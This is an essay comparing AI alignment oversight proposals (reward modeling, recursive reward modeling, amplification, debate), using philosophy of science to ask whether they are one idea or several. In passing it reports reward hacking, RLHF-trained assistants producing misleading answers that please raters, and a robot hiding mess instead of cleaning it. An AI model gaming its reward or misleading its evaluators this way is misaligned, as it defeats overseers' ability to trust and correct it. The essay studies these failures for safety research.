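# How to tell whether AI alignment research agendas are distinct or the same idea under different names

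## The proposals and why it matters whether they differ

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. One part of the field deals with supervision, in which developers have someone judge a model's output and then train the model to produce more of what was judged good. This works well enough until the output is too long or technical for anyone to check. Since 2017 researchers have proposed several ways around this problem, and the best known are reward modeling, recursive reward modeling, amplification and debate.

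The proposals resemble each other, partly because a small group of collaborators wrote them. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, co-wrote the 2018 papers that set out amplification and debate. Jan Leike of DeepMind, who led the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling, had worked with both of them on a forerunner in 2017. Knowing how each proposal works helps in judging whether they are one idea or several.

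### Training on human judgements

A program that plays Go can be trained directly on its score, a win or a loss. Most useful tasks have no such score, since no formula measures whether an answer was helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns a score from people. All the leading AI labs use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), supplied the template. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the clip they preferred. The researchers fitted a neural network, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each clip a total score R, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

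exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. A second network, which controls the robot, then learns by trial and error to get the highest predicted score it can. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula for one or demonstrate one in a robot's joints. About an hour of human attention was enough to teach a simulated robot to do one.

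*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned that gap between doing and recognising into an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It also listed cases where unaided people cannot evaluate the outcome, including machine code, a corporate network and a new gene in an existing ecosystem. In such cases, training still continues toward whatever the judge scores highly, and this sort of feedback "can reward behaviour that only appears correct" (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026).

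*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found evidence of this when it compared an AI assistant before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its answers got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase, and on one benchmark all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became much more common. On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, the increases were smaller, between roughly 4% and 10%. These were ordinary assistants, so the problem already appears in systems far from superhuman. Leike and colleagues reproduce a starker case from Atari, in which the predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well.

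It is also unclear how good the human signal was to begin with. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most of the major RLHF papers gave no figures in their methodology sections for how often annotators agreed with each other. Developers now often replace the annotators with a language model, which is cheaper, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a biased or overconfident AI judge distorts the objective too. Here, "judge" means the person or weaker model whose verdict supplies the training signal.

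The underlying problem is called scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. People also use the term loosely for methods that address the problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) splits the problem into two parts, which are how to train a model to compute a function that people cannot compute themselves and how to check that the trained model computes it.

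### One long proof, four ways to judge it

Judging whether a long proof is correct has become a real job. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 model-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more Lean versions as it obtained them.

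When a result comes with a certificate that a machine can check, its correctness no longer depends on a judge. In November an Anthropic researcher released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that would fill about 60,000 pages. Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people can barely read it, but the organisation behind Lean confirmed it the day after its release.

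The supervision proposals are for everything else, including proofs without a certificate and the much larger body of work, including a lot of software, that has no formal written definition of what counts as correct. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% worked in organisations that rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote.

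Suppose the proof runs to several hundred pages and has no certificate. The judge is a competent mathematician from another specialty who has one afternoon to spend on it. The developer wants to train a model that reads such proofs and reports correctly whether they are valid.

Under **reward modeling**, the model reads the proof and writes a report with its verdict. The judge picks the better of two reports, many times over, and a reward model learns to predict those picks. The developer then trains the report-writing model to score well with the reward model, which rewards it for writing reports this judge would like. A bare "yes" would be useless, because evaluating it is as hard as checking the proof. Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption, that evaluating is easier than producing, can fail for yes-or-no questions. They suggest also asking for an explanation, for which the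 assumption typically holds. But a judge with one afternoon to check several hundred pages could easily prefer a fluent report that misses the gap on page 140 to a clumsy one that finds it.

**Recursive reward modeling** gives the judge assistants that are themselves trained by reward modeling. The developer first trains an agent, A₁, on jobs small enough for the judge to evaluate alone, such as summarising a section or looking up whether a cited theorem covers the case at hand. The judge then uses A₁'s help to evaluate A₂'s reports on the whole proof. Once A₂ is good enough, it can help the judge evaluate A₃ on something harder, and so on. Each agent's reward is the assisted judge's score for that agent's own job. The helper jobs must together cover everything that needs checking, because training doesn't push A₂ to be careful about anything that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues leave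 open whether small mistakes by A₁ lead to larger ones in later agents or whether training can dampen them.

**Amplification**, which comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), trains a model to imitate what a judge can do with the model's help. To decide whether a proof is correct, the judge splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether Lemma 3 follows from Lemma 2 or whether the induction in section 5 starts from a true case. Copies of the current model answer these, and the judge combines the answers into a verdict, never having to see more than one piece of the proof at a time. The developer trains the model to produce that verdict directly, then repeats the cycle with copies of the improved model. At first the copies answer at random, so the judge can handle only questions a person can settle unaided. Once the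 model learns to answer those, its copies help the judge answer slightly harder ones, so the training target stays ahead of the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human answering a question with access to a model M, and the developer repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). The judge doesn't score the model's answers. The training signal is how closely they match what the judge and the copies produced together, although Christiano and colleagues allow for a later version that learns a reward from that output instead.

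**Debate** has two models, or one model in two roles, argue before the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) works through a similar example, with a proof thousands of pages long. One debater, Alice, claims that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Each turn narrows the dispute, until it depends on one inference that the judge can check without knowing the subject. The judge then names a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Alice cannot switch to another lemma if this one holds up, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake was.

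The judge has seen only one path through a huge proof. That path is good evidence only if Alice would have found a real flaw and Bob could not have persuaded the judge to dismiss it. This is why the paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. They expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking logical steps full of words they do not understand.

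### What depends on the answer

Papers from 2026 sort amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate in incompatible ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lists all three side by side as ways of using AI to amplify human judgement. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups amplification with recursive reward modeling, because both break a hard evaluation into easier ones, and treats debate separately as an adversarial method. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates debate from recursive reward modeling by who does the judging. In debate, a person weighs competing explanations, while recursive reward modeling delegates part of the judging to trained evaluators. The original papers don't settle how distinct the schemes are either. Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification. Irving and colleagues have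 a section on the "approximate equivalence" of debate and amplification, but they also call the equivalence "far from exact" there.

Funding is one reason it matters whether the proposals differ. A funder who backs a debate team and an amplification team may believe that this spreads the risk. If the two are versions of one idea, the funder has funded the same idea twice, and how bad that is depends on how strongly their failures are correlated. The funder also has no operating record to rely on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, so anyone choosing among them must rely on arguments and limited experiments.

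Whether the proposals differ affects which experiments count as evidence for which proposal. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy computational tasks, using a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the questions. The model learned at worst modestly more slowly than it did from the true answers, which is decent evidence that a model can learn from a target that keeps changing. This probably supports recursive reward modeling to some degree, since each round of training there also depends on the last, but recursive reward modeling, unlike imitation, gives the model a reward to exploit. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Their judge, a small neural network, recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. Amplification has no opponent searching for revealing pixels, so applying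 this result to it requires a further argument. Neither experiment had a human judge, and pooling the results would not fill that gap, which is the largest in both.

Mistakes about whether proposals differ also lead to misplaced credit and blame. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a single entry for "debate and amplification", which it explains as two models arguing while a human decides which argument is more compelling. That is a fair description of debate, but amplification involves no arguing. A reader who started from that entry could reject amplification because clever models will talk the judge into anything, which is a serious objection to debate. Credit is also misplaced when a team gets it for a new method that is an old one with a new label, or when an older proposal gets it for a result that depended on something the proposal lacks.

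Counting one idea twice makes the field seem to have more independent chances of success than it has, while merging two ideas that would fail for different reasons can lead people to drop both when only one has failed. Guarding against either mistake makes the other more likely. Suppose our mathematician cannot think of the question that would expose the gap on page 140. Basic amplification cannot expose it either, because the judge, or a model imitating the judge, writes the questions. Debate may still work, because a trained opponent has every incentive to find the gap. But Irving and colleagues add that this advantage disappears if the developer also trains amplification's question-writer as an adversary. Whether the two proposals differ here therefore depends on which version of amplification someone means, and on whether its researchers would still call the altered version theirs.

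It makes sense to start with the comparisons that take the least effort. Names are the quickest to check, but they are the weakest evidence of whether two proposals differ. The second comparison is of commitments, meaning what the researchers behind a proposal would keep if a test went against them. Philosophers of science call this the hard core of a research programme, which is a series of theories or designs developed over time around shared commitments. The third is formal power, or whether one scheme can in principle do whatever another can. The fourth is failures, or whether the same fact about people or models would make both proposals fail. The protocols people actually run need a separate comparison, because an experiment can leave out the feature that distinguished a proposal on paper. The record of progress comes last, because nobody can tell whether a proposal has advanced without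 knowing which results belong to it.

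## What philosophers use to tell research programmes apart

Scientists often revise a theory by correcting a constant or by adding or dropping an assumption. A historian who counted every version as a new theory would soon have thousands, so there has to be some reason to treat a revised version, but not a competitor's, as part of the same line of work. In the 1960s and 1970s, several philosophers of science proposed such reasons. They mainly wanted to know whether scientists change their minds rationally, but to ask that they first needed a way to tell lines of work apart, and this is the part that helps with alignment agendas.

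### What researchers refuse to blame

Scientists never test a law entirely by itself. To predict where a planet will be tonight, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, but also the planet's mass and last known position, a list of the other bodies that pull on it, and a theory of how the telescope works. Write C for the laws and B for all the rest. A failed prediction then gives this argument:

- If C and B are both true, the planet will be at point x.
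- The planet is not at point x.
- So C and B are not both true.

Logicians call this pattern modus tollens. It shows that there is a fault in C or B but not which one, so an astronomer who wants to keep C can always blame something in B.

Imre Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) builds an account of science on this freedom to choose what to blame. A programme's hard core is C, the part its researchers have decided not to blame. Its protective belt is B, the part they adjust or replace instead. Lakatos called the rule against blaming C the negative heuristic. The core is irrefutable only because its supporters have decided to treat it that way, so it can include a law that could be false.

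He used to explain this in lectures with an imaginary planet, p, that strays slightly from its predicted path. The Newtonian astronomer doesn't give up the law of gravitation. He supposes that an unknown small planet is pulling on p, works out its orbit and mass, and asks for a bigger telescope to look for it. If the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and sends up a satellite. If the satellite finds no cloud, he can still say that the theory behind its instruments was wrong. By then he has changed B three times and kept C the same.

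Lakatos thought this could describe an outstanding success, even though it looks like cheating, because each change gave astronomers something new to look for and some of those searches might succeed. He judged whether a programme was progressive or degenerating by whether changes to the belt brought new predictions. For counting programmes, all that matters is what the astronomer refuses to blame.

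A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for building and improving the belt. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. His third law requires the planet to pull on the sun too, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, ignoring their pull on each other, and after that he replaced the points with balls, a mathematical problem hard enough to delay the *Principia* by more than a decade. No observation prompted these changes. Newton knew that his early models were false and roughly what would replace them. Lakatos says he began to look anxiously at the facts only once he had included the planets' pull on one another.

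To compare two supervision proposals this way, a reader can ask what each team would keep if a test went badly and what it would build next if nothing went wrong. Suppose the mathematician who has one afternoon to judge a long proof hears two models debate it and accepts it despite a gap that breaks it. The debate team might blame his instructions, the time limit or a weak opponent. An amplification team whose judge missed the same gap might blame the way he split up the question. If both teams kept protecting the same assumption through many such failures, that would be good evidence that they belong to one programme.

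This evidence takes years to build up. Lakatos wrote in a note to *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that researchers develop a hard core slowly, by trial and error. A founding paper is therefore a poor guide to the core, and a proposal that few people have tested may not have one yet. He also allowed that researchers might have to abandon a core when their programme stops predicting anything new.

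### Cores that change

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought the history of science contradicts Lakatos's claim that each research programme has a fixed core. Gholson and Barker explain the objection in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan* (1985) with an example from physics. Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton were plainly developing one body of ideas, as they and their successors said. Yet historians have not found a core principle that all four accepted. Lakatos could not reply that they shared an unspoken principle, because on his account scientists use the core to make predictions, and we know how Copernicus and Newton made theirs.

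Copernicus did share something with Kepler, though, as did Kepler with Galileo and Newton with each of the others. The shared principle differs from pair to pair, but Laudan thought this sort of overlap was enough. His unit is the research tradition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* describes as a set of general assumptions about what exists in a domain and which methods suit its study. A tradition's members can give up any of these assumptions. Eighteenth-century Newtonians treated absolute space and time as beyond question. Newtonians a century later did not, but Laudan saw no reason to say they had stopped being Newtonians.

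Following Laudan means comparing researchers' commitments at particular dates. A debate researcher may defend different commitments in 2026 than in 2018, and the useful evidence is how much each year's commitments overlap with those of the year before. Comparing only the founding papers would miss any later convergence between two agendas or a split within one.

If a tradition can replace any of its assumptions, it is hard to say what makes it the same tradition afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a deep enough change looks like the start of a new tradition, but that if continuous work on problems is all that holds a tradition together, then all problem-solving belongs to a single tradition. It suggests looking beyond the ideas to their social and historical setting. In alignment, that would mean asking who worked with whom, which is easy to find out but biases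 the answer towards a single agenda, because so few people wrote the early papers.

Laudan's distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it helps to correct for this. As Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in his lecture *Frameworks* (2020), accepting an idea means treating it as true, while pursuing it means deciding to work on it, and it can be reasonable to pursue an idea one doesn't accept. Paul Christiano's work on both amplification and debate shows that he thought both were worth pursuing. His involvement is much weaker evidence that the two rest on the same commitments, since a person can sensibly pursue two ideas because they might fail for different reasons.

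### Solved problems that people copy

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous, and one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two ways he had used it. In 1969, Kuhn added a postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* to sort them out. He considered the deepest meaning to be the exemplar, a solved problem that scientists learn from and then imitate.

His example is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, or f = ma. A student can recite it and still be unable to do the exercises at the end of the chapter, because the law takes a different form in each. For a body of mass m that has fallen a distance s in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, it becomes

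mg = m(d²s/dt²).

For a pendulum of length l at angle θ it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²).

Kuhn argued that students learn to pick out the relevant forces and accelerations by working through examples, not from the formula. Two groups can therefore agree on a formula and use it quite differently. Solid-state physicists and field theorists both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but share only its more elementary applications.

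Alignment has slogans that could work like f = ma. Nearly everyone who works on these proposals would agree, for example, that the judge needs help from AI. But someone who learned alignment from the debate paper's example of Alice and Bob will ask where an opponent would attack in a new task, while someone who learned from amplification will ask how to divide the task into questions. Applying Kuhn's criterion means looking at which worked examples newcomers study, which tasks they reuse, and what they count as a solution.

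Kuhn originally defined a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm, and a paradigm as what such a community shares. These definitions are circular, so he later wanted researchers to identify the community first, from conferences, circulated drafts, letters and citations, and only then ask what its members share. He expected communities of perhaps a hundred people, sometimes many fewer, with the most able scientists belonging to several. By this standard, it would be a mistake to start with the label "debate researchers" and look for what those people have in common, because the label might not correspond to a real community.

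### Where the criteria disagree

Chemists in the early nineteenth century all used the rules about combining weights that came from John Dalton's atomic theory, but they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Kuhn counts them as one community. By Lakatos's criterion, they would belong to two programmes if some of them would have blamed almost any other assumption for a failed prediction before blaming atoms. Those chemists would then have had a core that their colleagues rejected.

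The two criteria disagree in the opposite direction about the physicists. If neither solid-state physicists nor field theorists would ever blame the Schrödinger equation, Lakatos's criterion gives a reason to group them together, but they have different exemplars, which is a reason to separate them. This wouldn't have troubled Kuhn, because he thought that communities exist at several levels, and both groups also belong to the larger community of physicists.

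Gholson and Barker describe how Lakatos's and Laudan's accounts differ over nineteenth-century theories of light. Physicists of the 1830s and 1840s took light to be a wave in an elastic substance called aether, which filled all space and every transparent object. To explain why light bends when it enters glass, they needed the aether inside the glass to differ from the aether outside. Some assumed that only its elasticity varied, and others that only its density did. These theories contradict each other, yet both grew out of the same assumptions. Laudan can call this one tradition containing two series of theories. Lakatos's programme is a single series in which each theory replaces the last, so it has no natural place for competing theories that share core assumptions and are held at the same time.

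The aether dispute is the closest of these cases to alignment, where amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling also started from many of the same assumptions. These three could count as one tradition with several branches under Laudan's criterion. Lakatos's criterion requires us to call them either one programme or three, and both answers are probably wrong.

The disagreements are less worrying than they look, because the criteria suit different decisions. A funder who fears that one false assumption could undermine both teams' work should compare commitments. A lab that wants to know whether engineers from one team could take over the other's experiments should compare exemplars. Nobody should expect the criteria to agree on a single correct number of programmes, however carefully people apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*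 observes that paradigms, programmes and traditions are all fuzzy concepts, most obviously when people apply them to real history.

### A trial run in psychology

Gholson and Barker tested whether these accounts work outside physics by applying them to the psychology of learning between about 1930 and 1970. They found two rival programmes. Conditioning theorists held that animals learn gradually, by strengthening links between particular stimuli and responses, while cognitive theorists held that they learn by testing hypotheses.

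One of their episodes is as clear a case of redirected blame as the imaginary planet. Experimenters trained animals to choose a 15 cm circle over a 10 cm one, then offered them 15 cm against 20 cm. The animals nearly always chose the 20 cm circle. They seemed to have learned "choose the larger", which was a problem for a theory that tied the response specifically to the 15 cm circle. In 1937 the conditioning theorist Kenneth Spence kept the core and changed the belt by proposing that habits and inhibitions spread to similar stimuli. His proposal explained the result and predicted that the preference for the larger circle would disappear if the animals had to choose between 20 cm and 25 cm, whereas the cognitive theorists expected it to continue. Experiments supported Spence, although later analyses found that the support was only broad.

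The criteria work less well for a shift that happened around 1960. Several leading mathematical psychologists had started out as conditioning theorists. Then experiments suggested that people learn some things all at once instead of gradually, and by 1962 one of the group, Frank Restle, was writing about subjects who test hypotheses. Gholson and Barker describe these psychologists as abandoning the conditioning programme for the cognitive one, but they also use them, in support of Laudan, as a clear example of a programme whose core changed. On the first description the researchers switched programmes, while on the second they stayed in one programme as it changed. Gholson and Barker never say how to choose between the two, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to count programmes.

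In Gholson and Barker's history, Einstein's programme took over the Lorentz transformations, a set of equations from a rival programme, but the two remained rivals. Similarly, two alignment agendas aren't the same just because one team adopts the other's technique. Gholson and Barker don't address whether accounts modelled on the physical sciences suit psychology in general. They show only that the accounts fit the episodes they chose, and alignment is further from physics than psychology is.

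### Designs and theories

So far the criteria have come from people trying to find out what the world is like. Debate, amplification and reward modeling are methods for training a model, and a method is neither true nor false. If it works badly, developers can change it, combine it with another or use it for something else. A developer can train debaters with a reward model, whereas a physicist could not accept both aether theories at once. Lakatos also thought that scientists with a strong programme choose their problems from their own plan and set urgent practical failures aside, which a company can't do when its deployed model is deceiving users.

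Researchers have kept citing Lakatos despite this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) counted 33 papers that cited him in the first 25 days of 2015, of which at most ten were straight philosophy. The others included work on informatics and design science. This suggests that people in those fields find his vocabulary useful, but it doesn't show that the vocabulary fits well.

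Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, found that researchers treat model types, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines, much as scientists treat paradigms and programmes. People committed to neural networks try to extend them to tasks the networks do badly, such as causal reasoning. When a network fails, they keep it and adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power. The 2012 ImageNet competition gave them an exemplar, a neural network whose success at classifying images convinced many researchers that the approach would work elsewhere.

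But Dotan and Milli point out that a model type is not a theory and does not consist of hypotheses, "at least not straightforwardly". Researchers may have hypotheses about which type will do best, but those are beliefs about model types, not parts of them. Dotan and Milli leave open how much theory-making matters to the older concepts, given that machine learning seems to reproduce so much of the behaviour without it.

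Unlike model types, each alignment proposal depends on a claim about the world, of the form "this procedure gives trustworthy behaviour under these conditions". For debate applied to the long proof, the claim might be that if two equally capable models argue by these rules before a competent mathematician, training will produce a model that correctly reports whether proofs are valid. That is a claim about people, models and training, and it could be false. The founding papers contain the beginnings of such claims. Debate's premise is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and reward modeling's is that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour.

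Once there is a claim, Lakatos's argument applies as before. The procedure, the conditions and the method of measuring trustworthiness together predict a result. If the result doesn't occur, the team can blame the judge, the training run, the measurements or the claim itself, and its choices over time reveal a core. This works only if somebody can check the conditions without knowing the result. A team that requires a "competent" judge, and then calls a judge incompetent whenever he picks the wrong debater, has made its claim untestable.

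I think this reply succeeds against the strong form of the objection, that the criteria cannot apply to designs at all.

Counting claims may give a different total from counting designs, because two different protocols can depend on the same claim about human judges, and two people can back the same protocol for different reasons. Counting claims also ignores cost, since a claim can be true of a procedure that is too expensive for any developer to run.

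Trustworthiness is also hard to observe in the cases that matter most. The astronomer could hope for a better telescope, but researchers who test supervision methods usually need tasks whose answers they know. They then have to argue that the result carries over to tasks whose answers nobody knows. That argument belongs to the protective belt, so a team can blame it for almost any disappointing experiment.

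Designers, unlike astronomers, can also change the conditions until their claim comes true. If debate fails with tired judges, a developer can hire more judges and shorten their shifts. If it still fails on long proofs, the developer can restrict it to short ones. Lakatos was suspicious of theories that survive by covering less, but *Frameworks* notes that Laudan thought narrowing a theory was sometimes necessary. Laudan seems closer to the truth for safety methods, because a procedure that works reliably on short proofs is worth having. But the restricted procedure may no longer address the problem people wanted it for.

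Finally, a team may persist with an agenda without believing the claim behind it. Lakatos quotes a warning from the philosopher John Watkins that a person may reject a doctrine as a statement of fact and still follow it as a prescription. A researcher could doubt that lying is harder than refuting a lie and still build debate systems because she has no better plan. Her persistence would then look like a hard core when it was only a decision about what to work on. The best way to tell the two apart is to check what she said, before the experiment, would change her mind about the claim, and whether she kept to it.

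## First comparison: look past the names

In November 2018, Leike and others at DeepMind announced recursive reward modeling as a new research agenda. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to a forum for alignment researchers, asked there whether it was a subset of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that Christiano's agenda might be getting more resources, but disappointed that, if so, DeepMind probably wasn't going to offer another approach whose chances of success were uncorrelated with Christiano's.

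Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. While developing the idea, his team had taken amplification to mean training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning. He now understood Christiano to mean a broad framework for training AI with a human in the loop. Debate, recursive reward modeling and even DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, seemed to him to be instances of it, and he wrote that it was not obvious to him what wasn't.

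Christiano answered that iterated amplification covers any training method with two parts that feed each other. One part makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task among several copies of it. The other, distillation, trains a single, faster agent on the output of those copies working together. He said recursive reward modeling fits this description, although he understood that DeepMind had developed it mostly independently. Debate did not obviously fit, though he and Irving expected that debate and amplification would either both work or both fail. He said he had meant the framework as a tool for analysis, not as a claim to have had the idea first, and that people would probably train systems this way even if they never read his work.

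Whether DeepMind took the idea from Christiano matters for credit, but it doesn't settle whether their ideas differ. People can reach the same idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Dai's worry about uncorrelated approaches depends only on whether the ideas differ.

Leike's first impression and Christiano's answer are also compatible, because Leike used "amplification" in a narrow sense and Christiano used it in a broad one. In the narrow sense, a model learns to imitate a judge who has help from copies of the model, which excludes recursive reward modeling. The broad sense includes it, but may also be wide enough to include a Go program, so a funder learns very little about whether two agendas would fail together from knowing that both fit the broad sense. By 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* had five entries with "amplification" in their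 names, plus separate entries for recursive reward modeling and debate.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have names for the two mistakes a reader can make here. The older name, the **jingle fallacy**, refers to treating different things as one because they share a name. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, credited it to a Professor Aikins, whom the psychologist Edward Thorndike had quoted in 1904. The example was "college student", which covers part-time and full-time students, new undergraduates and graduates, people who live on campus and people who take extension courses.

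Kelley added the **jangle fallacy**, which is treating one thing as two because it has two names. He criticized comparing a pupil's school achievement with their intelligence as if the tests measured separate things. He estimated that at least 90% of what they measured was the same. Judging a child stronger in one than the other meant relying on the remaining 10%, and he thought the tests were rarely good enough for that. If a pupil's achievement seemed to be 140% of what their intelligence would predict, he advised assuming the true figure was between 110% and 120%.

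Kelley thought the 10% was real, and he saw nothing wrong with using two words when that small difference was the topic. Small differences can matter in supervision proposals too, because a slight change in who gets rewarded for what could decide whether a method works. But nobody comparing debate with amplification has test scores to correlate, as Kelley did. Someone who calls the two "basically the same" is making an estimate like his 90% without the data, and should at least say which differences they are ignoring.

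"Process supervision" is a clear jingle. *The Oversight Game* (2025) uses it in the now usual sense of feedback on a model's intermediate reasoning steps. Some alignment researchers had earlier used it for a method they now call MONA, in which an overseer approves or disapproves of each step and the model gets no reward for what the step leads to later. A developer could grade every line of a model's argument and still reward the early lines for a good final result. That would be process supervision only in the current sense, and it would lack the older method's protection against a model that takes innocent-looking steps because they lead to reward later.

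The word "debate" has a similar problem. Some developers use it for setups in which several copies of a model compare and revise their answers, with no judge and no reward for winning. Such an experiment can show that models correct each other's mistakes, but it can't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, because nothing in the setup rewards lying.

### The changing meaning of "scalable oversight"

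The meaning of "scalable oversight", the name of the whole field, has shifted too. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and four others, the problem is a shortage of time. The paper describes a robot that cleans an office. A user could judge its work by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has that long for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, and it may learn to hide the mess instead of cleaning it up.

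The main remedy the paper discusses is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to infer it on the others. As a first experiment, the paper suggests showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and checking whether the agent learns almost as fast as it would if it saw every reward. The paper assumes that the rare detailed inspections are right, so the only difficulty is learning enough from a few of them.

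*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) shows the term's meaning changing. It first describes the problem as designers being unable to watch everything an AI does, and recommends semi-supervised learning. It then argues that human-level AI will turn this from a problem of data or effort into one of safety, because people won't be able to tell whether the system is deceiving them.

A year later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). They cited the 2016 paper when they introduced the term, which makes the new meaning look like the old one. *The Oversight Game* and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also credit the newer problem to the 2016 paper.

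The mathematician judging a long proof could face either problem. If he could check the proof properly in a month but has a thousand others waiting, he has the 2016 problem, and a good way to choose which proofs to check would help him. If he couldn't judge the proof however long he had, he has the 2022 problem. Choosing proofs better wouldn't make his verdicts reliable, so he would need something like debate or amplification, which are meant to improve the verdicts.

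Even careful experiments can mix a lack of knowledge with a lack of time. Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable AI assistant and two kinds of questions. Some were specialised exam questions, which were hard because the participants lacked the knowledge. The others were about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and the participants had five minutes. The story questions were hard only because of this limit, since the participants could have answered them without help if they had been given longer.

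The confusion has hidden a gap in the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, is unusual in quoting both definitions side by side. It reports no known work on how people could oversee AI output in bulk, such as all the code that automated researchers write. That problem is much closer to the 2016 one, but anyone who counted papers on "scalable oversight" would think it was getting plenty of attention.

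Several people have tried to fix the problem with a new name. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) called debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling "scalable alignment proposals". Researchers at Google DeepMind now prefer "amplified oversight". In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain that "scalable oversight" might also mean scaling across a large number of inputs, which is not their goal. The 2022 problem now has two names, and a reader who took them for two fields would commit the jangle fallacy. The new name could also cause a jingle, because "amplified" suggests amplification in particular, but Jain and colleagues also apply it to debate and AI critics.

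Their own experiment doesn't fit neatly under the new name. An AI rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict of human raters replaced its rating only on the 280 where it was least confident. This raised the accuracy of the ratings from 87.7% to 89.3%. The aim was to improve the ratings rather than save the raters work, but choosing which cases most need a person is the kind of research the 2016 paper called for.

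In a 2025 online discussion, one participant proposed that everyone drop the term "scalable oversight" because people use it in so many conflicting ways, and said that they mostly talked about "recursive techniques for reward generation". The second phrase is more informative because it specifies what the methods produce. Read strictly, it also excludes basic amplification, which generates answers for the model to imitate, not rewards.

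### What networks of authors and citations can show

Citations, like names, can mislead, because people cite the same work for very different reasons. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) uses "scalable oversight" to mean a society in which ethical judgement is so widespread that people in many roles notice when an AI system oversteps. To support treating oversight as a shared social capacity, it cites a 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues, who tested debate with language models as judges. A citation map would link the two works, although they have almost nothing in common beyond the phrase.

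The largest relevant network study uses joint authorship instead. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with 114 keywords for AI safety and 102 for AI ethics, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Based on the keywords, they labelled 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as a mixture.

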